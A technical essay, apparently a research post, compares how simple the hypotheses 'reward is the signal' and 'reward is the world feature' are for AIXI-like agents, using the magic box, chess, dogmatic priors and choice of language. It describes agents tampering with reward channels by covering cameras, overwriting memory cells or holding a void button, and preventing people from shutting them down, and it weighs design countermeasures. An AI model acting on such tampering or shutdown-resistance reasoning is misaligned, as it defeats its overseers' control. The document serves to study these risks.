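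The remaining choice is between "reward is the number on the box" and "reward is the number the camera sees". Each rule has to locate a familiar kind of object in the simulated world and read a number from it. If the camera's number takes 40 bits, the box's number might take 42, and the odds would be 4 to 1 in favor of the camera. But the box's number could just as easily take fewer bits, because one rule has to interpret digits on a display and the other digits in an image, and neither task seems much harder than the other.

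Similarly, in the grid of rocks and diamonds, "count the diamonds in the goal area" and "count the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area" are about equally long, so length gives little reason to prefer either.

In their article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter say that they use the box to introduce the important concepts and that the agent's behaviour generalises to other settings. The behaviour can generalise even if the size of the gap changes, because an agent would have reason to test both hypotheses whether the gap was 2 bits or 10. But the box is one of the worst examples to use as evidence for the strong claim, because it turns the intended feature into a number that the rule can simply read, whereas a person's satisfaction is not displayed anywhere in the same way.

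### Only the rules that fit

Many rules about the world are very short, so the signal rule is not shorter than all of them. Reward could be the fraction of the Moon that is lit, it could be 1 during daylight in Oxford and 0 at night, or it could always be 0.4. With a good world model available, each of these rules might take fewer than 40 bits. The claim that the signal rule is shortest can therefore cover only rules that fit the data.

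The data quickly eliminate rules that have nothing to do with the channel. Suppose that each reward is one of 100 equally likely values. An unrelated rule then matches $n$ rewards in a row with probability $100^{-n}$. There are about $10^{12}$ programs of fewer than 40 bits, so even if all of them were valid rules, only about one would still fit by luck after six rewards. After ten rewards, the chance that any of them still fits is about one in a hundred million.

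Crude substitutes for the intended feature take longer to rule out because they correlate with it. For example, "reward is how broadly the person is smiling" could be right most of the time. Hutter handles such approximate theories by adding a table that corrects all their mistakes and counting the table as part of the theory's length. A crude theory can then be as short as an exact one, but only while its table is short.

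Suppose, again for illustration, that the rule about smiling takes 25 bits and gives the right reward 99 times in 100. Each correction takes about 15 bits, roughly 8 to identify which reward was wrong and 7 to specify what it should have been. The rule is 15 bits shorter than the 40-bit signal rule, so about one correction cancels its advantage. Over 10,000 rewards it makes about 100 mistakes, and the rule and its table of corrections then take about 1,500 bits, five times as many as the full definition of satisfaction.

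The strong claim needs data that are plentiful, precise and varied. If the person has given only twenty ratings, each a thumbs up or a thumbs down, a rule about smiling might fit perfectly and be the shortest hypothesis. If the agent has received a reward of 1 at every step, "reward is always 1" fits and is shorter than any rule that mentions keyboards or people. An agent that believed this would have no reason to prefer any action over another, including tampering.

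Whenever the person means 0.7 but mistakenly types 0.6, the rule "reward is the person's satisfaction" needs a correction that the rule "reward is the number entered" doesn't. If the person is careless, the gap in bits therefore grows as the record gets longer. A perfect reporting device, such as the magic box, would prevent this growth.

### From the shortest program to the odds

Premise 6 makes the agent's belief in a hypothesis depend on the hypothesis's length in bits. Without it, the agent might accept that the signal hypothesis is 260 bits shorter and still consider it less likely. For example, a prior that penalised memory use could favour a longer program that needed less memory.

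Even with a universal prior, the gap between the two shortest programs can overstate the odds. "Satisfaction" is a vague word, and a program has to define it exactly. A great many definitions could fit every reward so far but differ on unusual cases. If $2^{100}$ definitions of 300 bits each fit the record, their combined weight equals that of a single 200-bit definition. The effective gap then falls from 260 bits to 160. That would still leave odds of about $10^{48}$ to 1, but if the gap between the shortest programs were only 10 bits, far fewer alternatives would reverse the odds.

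### A chain of hypotheses

The wire and the memory cell each give a further hypothesis about reward, alongside the box and the camera. Everitt and colleagues divide the process that produces a reward into two stages. A feature of the state $S_t$ first produces an observation, and an implemented reward function, usually a computer program, then turns the observation into a reward. In a simplified form of their notation,

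$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t), \qquad R_t = R(O_t;\, \Theta^R_t).$$

The parameter $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the relevant features of the world appear in the observation, and $\Theta^R_t$ describes the reward function. An agent can tamper with $\Theta^O_t$ by covering the lens with a picture, or with $\Theta^R_t$ by rewriting the program. In the box example, the screen comes before both the observation and reward stages, the camera image lies between them, and the wire and the memory cell come after both.

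| Reward is the number ... | Does a paper over the lens change the reward? | Does rewriting the software change it? | Does overwriting the memory cell change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the box's screen | No | No | No |
| in the camera image | Yes | No | No |
| in the wire after the software | Yes | Yes | No |
| in the memory cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hypothesis about the screen is a world-state hypothesis if the screen is always right. The number on the magic box is, so maximising it is as good as maximising what it measures. If the screen were an ordinary monitor showing what a person had typed, it would be the first link in the channel, and the agent could tamper with it.

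A rule about the last link in the chain that carries the reward is not obviously the shortest. A rule about the wire or the memory cell can use the number there directly, while a rule about the camera image has to convert a picture of the number. The camera rule can copy the conversion software that the world model already simulates, but it needs a few extra bits to specify that the reward follows the original software even if someone later rewrites it.

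Locating the right memory cell could take more bits than locating the wire. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has about two billion cells of eight bytes each, so an address takes 31 bits. But if the program already has to find the place where observations enter the agent's computer, locating the right cell from there may take only a few more bits.

The world model may not contain memory cells at all. A model can predict a great deal about cameras and cables without simulating the inside of a computer, and the hypothesis about the cell would then need additional code. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* does describe an advanced agent that considers the stored number. The agent might suppose that its reward is the number its operator gives or the number its computer has stored, and it might consider whether it could trick the operator into starting a process that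 altered the stored number. The shortest hypothesis therefore probably takes the reward from the point nearest the agent's algorithm, among those the world model already simulates, as long as the number there is easy to read.

The weights of the hypotheses within the channel add up. If the wire and the memory cell take 40 bits each and the camera image takes 43, their combined weight is slightly more than twice that of a single 40-bit hypothesis, which is equivalent to saving about one bit. This makes no practical difference against a definition of satisfaction that is 260 bits longer, but it could decide which side has more weight in the magic box case, where the gap is only a couple of bits in either direction.

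The agent's behaviour may not depend much on which of these links it settles on. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen considers an agent that takes its reward to be the value in a memory cell and sets that value to the maximum. It would expect people to shut it down the next day if it did nothing else. So it would also have to stop anyone from switching off the computer or overwriting the cell, just as an agent that took its reward to be the camera's number would have to protect the camera.

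## When is the world-state hypothesis the shorter one?

The world-state hypothesis is shorter when the agent would have to enlarge its world model considerably just to describe the reward channel. The agent in the satisfaction example didn't have to, because its world model already contained the keyboard. By contrast, Cohen's chess player needs no model of a computer or a planet, and adding one takes so many bits that both the weak and the strong claims fail.

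### Chess in bits

Consider an agent that sees a chessboard, chooses moves, and receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Its world model has to contain the rules of chess and some account of how its opponents play. Suppose the rules take 2,000 bits and the account of the opponents takes 5,000. The rules already define a win, so "reward is 1 when I win" might add only 10 bits, for a total of 7,010.

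In a world that contains only a chessboard, the reported result never differs from the real one, so the two hypotheses make the same predictions. A program that distinguishes them has to describe some way for the report to be wrong, so it has to include the planet Earth from Cohen's example and the computer that simulates the game. It also has to predict which moves would change the reported result without winning the game. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen's only suggestion is that the agent might use its pawn moves to send a message to the people watching, and he admits that this would be tricky.

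Suppose that the planet, the people and the computer take 20,000 bits to describe, which is an eighth of Hutter's guess for physics alone, and that finding and reading the computer's verdict takes 40 more. The signal hypothesis is then 27,040 bits long, which is 20,030 bits longer than the world-state hypothesis, so the prior odds against it are about $10^{6030}$ to 1.

No realistic future is long enough to make a test worthwhile at those odds. An agent that won a game every second for a million years would collect a total reward of about $3 \times 10^{13}$, or $2^{45}$. If running the test meant giving up one game, the agent should run it only if the gap was less than about 45 bits. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because even if the 20,000-bit figure were twenty times too high, the gap would still be about 1,000 bits.

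*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the opposite point with the example of an agent that plays a board game and tampers with the sensor that counts the score. But the example is about agents that can act "sufficiently broadly", and an agent that can reach the sensor needs a model of much more than the board.

### How the channel becomes cheap

Let $M$ be the smallest world model that fits the agent's observations, and let $M^+$ be the same model with the reward channel added. Write $X$ for the number of bits that the addition takes. The world-state hypothesis is shorter when

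$$\ell(R_w \mid M) \;<\; X + \ell(R_s \mid M^+).$$

The left side is the number of bits needed to define the feature, and the right side is the number needed to model the channel and then read it. In the satisfaction example, $X$ was zero, so only the two reward rules mattered. The agent ignores the signal hypothesis altogether only if the right side exceeds the left by at least $k$ bits, where $k$ is again the largest gap at which a test is worthwhile.

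The table gives illustrative figures for three agents that all receive their reward for winning at chess.

| Agent | Bits to add the channel ($X$) | Signal rule | World-state rule | Shorter hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays chess and does nothing else | 20,000 | 40 | 10 | World-state, by 20,030 |
| Plays on a real board with a camera and a robot arm | 500 | 40 | 40 | World-state, by 500 |
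| Plays chess and also repairs computers and cameras | 0 | 40 | 45 | Signal, by 5 |

The world-state rule gets slightly longer down the table because the agent has to find the chessboard in a larger world, but almost all of the change comes from $X$. Cohen says his third assumption can hold for an agent in one setting and fail for the same agent in another, depending on the environment and how people deliver the reward.

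The weak claim becomes true before the strong one. Suppose the agent with the robot arm gradually learns more about the equipment around it, so that $X$ falls from 500 towards zero. If $k$ is 45 bits, the agent finds a test worthwhile once $X$ drops below 45. At that point it still considers the world-state hypothesis more than ten trillion times as likely as the reward-signal hypothesis.

A larger world model gives a shorter total description only if its better predictions save more bits than the model adds. If a program can't predict what a camera will show, it has to store the images, which soon takes more bits than a model of the camera. In chess, the savings could build up more slowly. Suppose a program that knows only chess needs 3 bits to record each move by a human opponent, and a program that also models people, including their habits and tiredness, needs 2.99. After two million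 moves, or 50,000 games of 40 moves each, the second program has saved 20,000 bits. It could use those bits to model a planet without making the total description longer, although a model of tired chess players need not include the computer that reports the result. An agent that only ever plays against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in training, has no human moves to predict, so modeling people saves no bits in this way.

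### Pointing to a feature by reference

A world-state rule can refer to its feature through the channel, as in "whatever this box reports on", instead of describing the feature in full. The rule about the number on the magic box was a shortcut of this kind.

The shortcut also works for a person's satisfaction. A rule by reference can start from the 40-bit signal rule and trace back to whatever in the person normally determines what they type. If a procedure for tracing causes through the simulated world takes 60 bits and specifying how far back to go takes 5, the rule needs 105 bits instead of 300, and the signal hypothesis is shorter by 65 bits instead of 260. If the world model already traces causes for its own predictions, the procedure might add only 5 bits, and the gap would be 10.

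When a hypothesis refers to a feature instead of defining it, the gap in length depends on how many bits it takes to trace the path from the channel to the feature, however complicated the feature is. A feature that would take a million bits to define takes no more bits to refer to than a simple one, as long as the world model represents it. But a rule that starts at the channel and goes further will usually be a little longer than one that stops there. The strong claim can therefore still be true even if the difference in length is too small to matter much.

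The rule also has to keep referring to the same thing when the agent tampers. "Whatever the camera is pointing at now" would refer to the sheet of paper as soon as the agent held it up, so it would give the same rewards as the signal hypothesis. "Whatever the camera was pointing at on step 1" keeps referring to the box, and mentioning step 1 takes only a few bits.

How far back the rule goes also matters. If an ordinary monitor replaces the magic box, its screen is part of the channel, so the rule has to go one step further, to "whatever the monitor reports on", to reach the world. If the rule went a step too far, it would reach the causes of the person's satisfaction, such as good weather, which would fit the rewards less well in a long record.

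### Features the world model already uses

If the world model already has a concept of satisfaction, the reward rule can point to it. The earlier estimate of 50 bits for this pointer assumed that all pointers have the same length. A shorter program gives short codes to the concepts it uses often and long codes to the rest, as Morse code does with letters. In the best such code, a concept that accounts for a fraction $f$ of all uses takes about $-\log_2 f$ bits.

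This can make the world-state hypothesis shorter even when the world model contains the channel. Suppose one in every thousand uses refers to the person's satisfaction, and one in every million refers to the keyboard that delivers the reward. Pointing to satisfaction then takes 10 bits, and pointing to the keyboard takes 20. If turning either into a reward takes 10 more bits, the world-state rule takes 20 bits in total and the signal rule takes 30. The strong claim is false for this agent, which considers the world-state hypothesis about a thousand times more likely. But the 10-bit gap is far below 45 bits, so the agent would still want to test the signal hypothesis.

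An agent might also acquire a concept of the feature before a concept of the channel. *Scheming AIs* considers models that people train by rating their answers. Before such a model understands its own training, it may know too little about the reward process to have goals concerning it, yet it could already have something close to a concept of human approval. During that period $X$ is large and the feature has a short description, so both sides of the inequality favour the world-state hypothesis.

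### Finding a wire in a physical universe

Estimates of 30 or 40 bits for the signal rule assume that the world model contains keyboards and cables as ready-made objects. But even when a world model is very short, it can take many bits to locate something in it. Hutter gives the extreme example of a string made by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another. A tiny program can print this string, which contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of the visible universe. But specifying where that record is in the string takes as many bits as the record itself, so using the short program doesn't make the total description any shorter.

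In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an illustrative figure for the number of bits needed to find a real channel. His agent, A, runs an approximation of AIXI on a computer in an indestructible box. A receives all its input through one wire, W1, and sends out its actions through another, W2. Christiano assumes that A can infer a short description of the whole universe, and that a program needs another 10,000 bits to specify which voltages to read from W1, which to set on W2, and at what times.

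Christiano then compares two programs that A might use to explain its inputs.

- Model 1 simulates the universe, sets W2 to A's outputs, and returns what arrives on W1.
- Model 2 simulates the universe, ignores A's outputs, and returns what arrives on W1.

Model 2 predicts equally well because the simulated universe includes A's computer, which puts the right bits on W2 by ordinary physics. It is also shorter because it needs no instructions for locating W2 or overriding the voltages there. Christiano estimates the difference at around 10,000 bits. When a commenter pointed out that Model 2 still needs instructions for locating W1, he agreed that locating W2 from there would take substantially fewer bits, but thought it would still take enough for his argument to work.

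In Model 2, A's actions make no difference, so they all have the same expected reward and A's choice depends on less likely programs. Christiano's deliberately silly example, Model 3, is the same as Model 2 except that a large reward follows if A outputs a certain string of 19 binary digits. Model 3 might need only a few dozen bits more than Model 2, so it has far more weight than Model 1. A would output the string, fail to get the large reward, and try another string. A commenter objected that for each program that adds reward after a string, another subtracts it, so their effects should cancel. Christiano thinks it possible but extremely unlikely that all the strange programs cancel.

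### Are actions free?

Another commenter replied that AIXI's prior charges nothing for actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out the difference formally. They compare AIXI with a variant that they call joint AIXI, which has to explain its own actions as well as its observations and rewards. In the notation used for AIXI earlier, the weights that the two agents give to a record of $t$ steps are, up to a constant factor,

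$$\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})\,=\,e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{q\,:\,U(q)\,=\,a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t *} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Programs in AIXI's sum, on the left, receive the actions as input. In joint AIXI's sum, on the right, they have to produce the actions too. (The asterisk allows any further output.)

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the consequences with a simple environment in which each reward copies the agent's latest action, 0 or 1. A short program that copies its input explains every reward, so the probability that AIXI gives to the true sequence of rewards never falls below a fixed positive number. For joint AIXI, they prove that this probability falls to zero for some sequences of actions. They assume that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*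 points out that they meant joint AIXI as an illustration of what goes wrong rather than as a good design.

The reply is right about AIXI's formula, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano. Model 2 needs no extra bits for the actions either, because it gets them from the simulated computer. Receiving the actions as input gives Model 1 an advantage only if the simulation can't predict exactly what A will do. Suppose the simulation leaves one bit of each action undetermined, and A's later inputs depend on that bit. Model 2 then has to store a bit at every step, while Model 1 reads it from its input. After 10,000 actions, Model 2 has stored 10,000 extra bits, which is enough to offset Model 1's whole disadvantage.

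Exact AIXI is a favourable case for Model 1 because no program can simulate its policy in general. But a computable approximation might be easy to predict. Christiano also notes that if A can observe its own hardware, Model 1 loses most of its advantage, because it then has to predict what the hardware does.

If the reply succeeds, the comparison between the signal and world-state hypotheses does not change. Both need the same number of bits to let the agent's actions affect the world, so those bits cancel. The reward channel still requires bits, because every program has to output the rewards.

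If Christiano is right, the odds between the two hypotheses may also be unchanged, but they barely affect what the agent does. Model 2 predicts the same reward whether or not A's outputs would put a sheet of paper in front of a camera, so it is neither a signal hypothesis nor a world-state hypothesis. Programs like Model 3 have more weight than either, and A would spend its time on arbitrary strings instead of its reward channel.

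Joint AIXI might favour the signal hypothesis more than AIXI does. A program that has to explain the agent's actions may do so by modelling the agent's computer, and the reward channel ends at that computer, so $X$ would be smaller.

The bits that Christiano counts for locating a wire matter most when the reward has its own wire, because every program must specify the wire that carries the observations, but only the signal hypothesis must also specify the one that carries the reward. Suppose the world model contains only particles, and locating and reading the reward wire takes another 1,000 bits. If the designers want the agent to keep a room warm, the world-state rule needs only the particles' average kinetic energy in a certain region. That might take 300 bits, which would make the world-state hypothesis 700 bits shorter. Defining a person's satisfaction in terms of particles would take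 far more than 1,000 bits, so the signal hypothesis would be shorter for that feature.

### Making the signal hypothesis longer on purpose

Designers could also try to lengthen the signal hypothesis by adding the button described in the Hear This Idea interview. During training, someone presses the button to tell the agent that rewards from a covered camera don't count. The signal hypothesis then needs an exception for those times.

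The exception is easy to add because the agent sees no valid reward while the button is down. As Cohen points out, the signal hypothesis can therefore predict any other number for those times. In one version, the reward is 0 while someone presses the button, and in another it is 1. If there are 100 possible rewards, specifying one takes about 7 bits. But there are about 100 such versions, and their combined weight is roughly that of a single version without those 7 bits. The effective added length therefore comes from locating the button and stating the condition, which might take 35 bits.

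In the magic box example, the signal hypothesis was perhaps 2 bits shorter. The button would make it 33 bits longer than the world-state hypothesis, putting the odds against it at almost 9 billion to 1. Those odds would deter an agent with a short future from testing it. An agent that expected a reward every second for a million years would still run a test that meant giving up one full reward, because its limit is about 45 bits. Holding up a sheet of paper might sacrifice only a thousandth of a reward, which would raise the limit to about 55 bits.

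Tampering would still appeal to an agent that believed either version. If it thought reward was 0 while the button was down, it would want to cover the camera and keep people away from the button. If it thought reward was 1, it could hold the button down. It could not discover its mistake from the result, because no reward counts while the button is down.

It would be difficult to add enough complications of this kind to rule out the signal hypothesis, because exceptions with a common pattern need only one description. Marking a thousand rewards as void with the same button adds no more to the signal hypothesis's length than marking one. Thirty different buttons could add about 1,000 bits if each needed its own exception, but "unless someone signals that the reward is void" might cover them all. A program can make its exception depend on whatever physical signal people use. Designers would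 need many exceptions with no short common description, and would have to avoid complicating the world-state hypothesis by the same amount.

The interviewer also suggested tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Cohen replied that tampering would already be hard, since he thought the agent would have to take over the world to succeed, and that the button was meant to obscure how the reward process works. A cage lowers $k$ by making the agent give up more to run a test, while a button makes the signal hypothesis longer. The two could work together, but an agent that could test the signal hypothesis without giving up anything would have reason to do so however long that hypothesis was.

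## Does the answer depend on the programming language?

In principle, the answer does depend on the language. All the lengths so far assume one fixed programming language, and someone can design another in which the shorter hypothesis becomes the longer one. Ordinary languages probably disagree by much less, so switching between them could reverse a gap of two bits but should not reverse a gap of thousands.

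### What changes when the language changes

The invariance theorem limits how much two languages can disagree. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each discovered it independently in the 1960s. It applies to universal languages, meaning those that can run any program from any other language with the help of a suitable interpreter. If $U$ and $V$ are two such languages, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

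$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \leq c,$$

where $K_U(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$ in $U$. The constant depends on the two languages but not on $x$.

The proof uses an interpreter, written in $U$, that runs programs from $V$ and has length $i_{UV}$. Putting it in front of the shortest $V$ program for $x$ gives a $U$ program for $x$, so $K_U(x) \leq K_V(x) + i_{UV}$. Swapping the languages gives $K_V(x) \leq K_U(x) + i_{VU}$, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

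An interpreter doesn't change what a program does, so a signal hypothesis is still a signal hypothesis after translation. The theorem therefore applies to $L_s$ and $L_w$, the lengths of the shortest signal and world-state hypotheses. One of them could rise while the other falls, so the gap $G = L_w - L_s$ can change by as much as the two interpreters together:

$$|G_U - G_V| \leq i_{UV} + i_{VU}.$$

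If each interpreter takes 1,000 bits, which is only 125 bytes, a gap of 260 bits in one language could be anything from −1,740 to 2,260 bits in the other. Because the gap could be negative, the theorem doesn't determine which hypothesis is shorter in the other language.

Müller notes in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* that a fixed constant hardly matters for long enough strings, but that work on artificial intelligence often deals with short ones. The comparison between the two hypotheses is like the short-string case, however long the agent's record becomes. More rewards don't widen the gap between the hypotheses' description lengths, so the gap never outgrows the constant.

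A careless typist is a partial exception. If the satisfaction rule needs a 15-bit correction for each typing error, 150 errors add 2,250 bits to the gap, which is more than the two interpreters could remove. But this argument works only against rules that equate reward exactly with satisfaction. The rule "reward is whatever number this particular person types" needs no corrections, and it still excludes numbers that the agent types itself.

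### A language with an instruction for satisfaction

Müller shows how easy it is to design a language that makes a chosen string simple. Suppose $s$ is the result of a million coin tosses. An ordinary computer almost certainly has no short program for $s$, so its universal prior gives $s$ a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second computer could print $s$ when its program is "0", and run any program $y$ as the ordinary computer would when given "1" followed by $y$. This computer is still universal, and each of the ordinary computer's programs becomes only one bit longer, but the probability of $s$ is at least one half.

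The same trick works for human satisfaction. Let $N$ be the language of the earlier example, where the world model takes 160,000 bits, the signal rule 40 and the satisfaction rule 300. We can define a new language $N^+$ as follows.

- A program "1" followed by $y$ runs $y$ as $N$ would.
- A program "0" followed by a world model runs that world model and sets the reward to the person's satisfaction, using the 300-bit rule, which is now part of the language.

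| Language | Signal hypothesis | World-state hypothesis | Shorter hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 160,040 bits | 160,300 bits | Signal, by 260 |
| $N^+$ | 160,041 bits | 160,001 bits | World-state, by 40 |

In $N^+$ the odds are about a trillion to one (40 bits) against the signal hypothesis, so the strong claim is false. The weak claim could still be true, because 40 bits is within the 45-bit limit of the agent with a million years ahead of it.

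The weak claim also fails in a more extreme language, where the program "0" is the entire world-state hypothesis, including the planet and the keyboard, and "1" introduces ordinary programs as before. The signal hypothesis still takes 160,041 bits, but the world-state hypothesis takes only one, so no test is worthwhile.

One can just as easily rig a language in favour of the signal hypothesis by giving it a one-bit instruction for the reward channel. The instructions that real programming languages have for reading a number from an input port don't give the signal hypothesis this advantage, because they read a port on the machine running the program. The signal rule has to read a port in the simulated world, and no ordinary language has an instruction for that.

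### How a bad language can ruin AIXI

A poor choice of language does limited harm to pure prediction. When an agent uses the universal prior to predict a computable sequence of bits, it makes at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity in total errors. By the invariance theorem, changing the language changes this bound by at most a constant.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such protection. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn about the ones it avoids, so a mistaken belief about an untried action can last forever.

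Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". Choose any policy $\pi$ that a computer can carry out, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the agent's first departure from it. Then combine the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi.$$

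The new mixture is still universal, because it gives some weight to every environment that $\xi$ does. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. Departing from $\pi$ can bring reward only if $\nu$ is wrong, and the agent gives this a probability of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With rewards between 0 and 1, AIXI therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects an average reward above $\varepsilon$ from doing so. If $\pi$ predicts only one bit in three correctly, so will AIXI, which is worse than guessing at random.

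A dogmatic prior could also determine whether AIXI tampers. Let $\pi$ be a policy that never touches the camera, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01, and suppose that following $\pi$ yields an average reward of 0.4. AIXI will then never hold up a sheet of paper, even if the signal hypothesis is 260 bits shorter than its rival. The mixture preserves the odds between the two hypotheses, but it adds a third possibility, with much more weight, in which any departure from $\pi$ is disastrous. A different $\pi$ could make AIXI cover the camera on its first step. We can therefore predict AIXI's behaviour from the length gap only if the rest of the prior is sensible.

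Designers could get a safe and useful agent this way only by first writing a good policy themselves, which is the hard part. AIXI would then just carry it out.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions. They use a language in which every program starts with an $m$-bit key that determines which of the agent's actions to flip before the rest of the program receives them. Because all keys are equally likely, every sequence of actions leads to the same expected reward, so AIXI has no reason to prefer leaving the camera alone over covering it.

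The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter discuss one such agent, BayesExp, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts on it for a while. More exploration makes the choice of language less important, but also makes tampering more likely. An agent that explored thoroughly would probably cover the camera at some point, even if its language made the signal hypothesis very long. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

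### Do natural languages agree?

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) dismisses rigged languages as a "philosophical nuisance" because they occur only when someone deliberately designs them. It relies on the short compiler assumption, which is that for any two natural languages, a short program in one can run every program in the other.

It is hard to decide what counts as short. An interpreter for $N^+$ written in $N$ needs little more than the 300-bit satisfaction rule, so a limit of 1,000 bits would count $N^+$ as natural. It would also count some dogmatic priors as natural. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, running ordinary programs in a dogmatic language with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes only 7 extra bits. An interpreter for the dogmatic language written in an ordinary one has to describe $\pi$, which takes few bits if $\pi$ is a simple policy such as always doing nothing.

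The assumption also needs a reference language that everyone accepts. The *Treatise* admits that choosing the most natural language for this purpose is circular. Müller tried to avoid this by using the fact that rigged computers are hard to imitate. His ordinary computer needs a million extra bits to imitate the rigged one, which needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one. He considered a random walk in which each computer reads random bits and turns into whichever computer those bits make it imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the computers it visited most often could count as the natural ones. Müller proved that the walk never settles, because it can wander off forever along a chain of computers that mostly imitate slightly altered copies of themselves.

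Theorists generally respond by proving only results that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts something as a prediction of its theory only if it holds whichever machine one chooses. The strong claim fails this test because it is true of the satisfaction example in $N$ and false in $N^+$. The claim that the world-state hypothesis is shorter fails for the same reason. *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013), which studies languages built from small sets of basic functions, concludes that the choice of language matters even when only simple hypotheses are considered.

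A better defence of the strong claim than assuming a short compiler is that two languages nobody has rigged will tend to lengthen or shorten both rules together. The 2,000-bit limit in the earlier example is a worst case. If arithmetic takes more code in one language, every rule that uses arithmetic gets longer. The gap between the rules' lengths changes only when a language treats keyboards and satisfaction differently, and an ordinary language has no special features for either.

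A shared world model could reduce the disagreement further. Suppose the simulated world contains a computer with a Python interpreter. A reward rule can then use Python by pointing to that interpreter, which might take 50 bits instead of the 1,000 needed to write one. If the world model contains interpreters for both languages being compared, switching between them can change the gap between the reward rules by at most about 100 bits. The table applies both limits to the earlier examples.

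| Example | Shorter hypothesis in the original language | Could a 100-bit change reverse this? | Could a 2,000-bit change reverse this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that only plays chess | World-state, by 20,030 | No | No |
| Chess with a camera and a robot arm | World-state, by 500 | No | Yes |
| Satisfaction, with a full definition | Signal, by 260 | No | Yes |
| Satisfaction, already in the world model | Signal, by 10 | Yes | Yes |
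| Magic box | Signal, by 2 | Yes | Yes |

Refuting the weak claim takes a larger change than refuting the strong one. When satisfaction is already in the world model, a change of just over 10 bits refutes the strong claim, but refuting the weak claim for an agent with a limit of 45 bits takes a change of 55 bits.

The 100-bit limit depends on both languages using the same world model, and they might not. The shortest world model could be organised around particles in one language and around people in another, and only the second would make satisfaction easy to point to. Even if the languages share a world model, one of them could be like $N^+$, which has a one-bit instruction for satisfaction whatever the model contains. That instruction saves fewer bits if the world model already has the concept, because it then replaces a 50-bit pointer instead of a 300-bit definition.

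### Adding up all the programs

Even in a single language, several longer programs can together outweigh the shortest one, as *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* shows with a small example. One 4-bit program predicts that the next digit is 0, and three 5-bit programs predict that it is 1. The shortest program has a weight of $1/16$, but the other three have a combined weight of $3/32$, so the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of 1. The essay proposes measuring the complexity of a function $f$ by

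$$-\log_2 \sum_{p \text{ computes } f} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

instead of by the length of its shortest program.

The motivation is that programs often contain arbitrary choices. A program that draws a three-dimensional room has to put the origin somewhere, but a similar program exists for every other choice, so the bits that specify the origin shouldn't count against the room's simplicity.

A theorem that Leonid Levin proved in 1974 limits how much a hypothesis can gain in this way. The total weight of all the programs that print a given string and then stop is at most a constant multiple of the weight of the shortest one, as *The coding theorem* proves in full. The proof uses a procedure that runs every program in parallel and totals the weight behind each output. Whenever a string's total first passes $2^{-n}$, the procedure gives that string a new code of about $n$ bits. A fixed program can decode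 any of these codes by repeating the procedure, so a string with many long programs must also have a fairly short one. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (Vitányi, 2012) proves a version for lengths that take other information as given, as the lengths of the reward rules do with the world model, though this version requires an unusual definition of conditional probability.

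The constant again depends on the language. If it corresponds to 10 bits, duplicate programs could reverse the 2-bit gap for the magic box but remove only a small part of a 260-bit gap.

Levin's theorem covers programs with identical output, so it doesn't limit the combined weight of programs whose outputs differ, such as the many definitions of satisfaction that fit the record. To match a 40-bit signal rule, those definitions would need a combined weight of $2^{-40}$. This means that a reward rule written by tossing coins would need about one chance in a trillion of being a definition of satisfaction that fits the record. That is possible if the world model has a concept of satisfaction that takes few bits to specify, but much less plausible if every adequate definition needs hundreds of specific bits.

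The signal hypothesis has variants too, such as "reward is the number from the keyboard, except on Tuesdays from next year". These don't favour either side, because adding the same exception to the satisfaction rule takes about the same number of bits.

### Planners and rewards

The closest proved result is about a different problem, inferring what people want from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) suppose that an observer knows a person's policy $\pi$, which is what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split $\pi$ into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits if $p(R) = \pi$.

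Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs $\pi$, so every reward function is part of some pair that fits. A preference for short programs need not pick out the sensible pair, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that three degenerate pairs are among the simplest.

- The planner ignores its reward function and always outputs $\pi$, and the reward is always 0.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
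- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the one in the previous pair.

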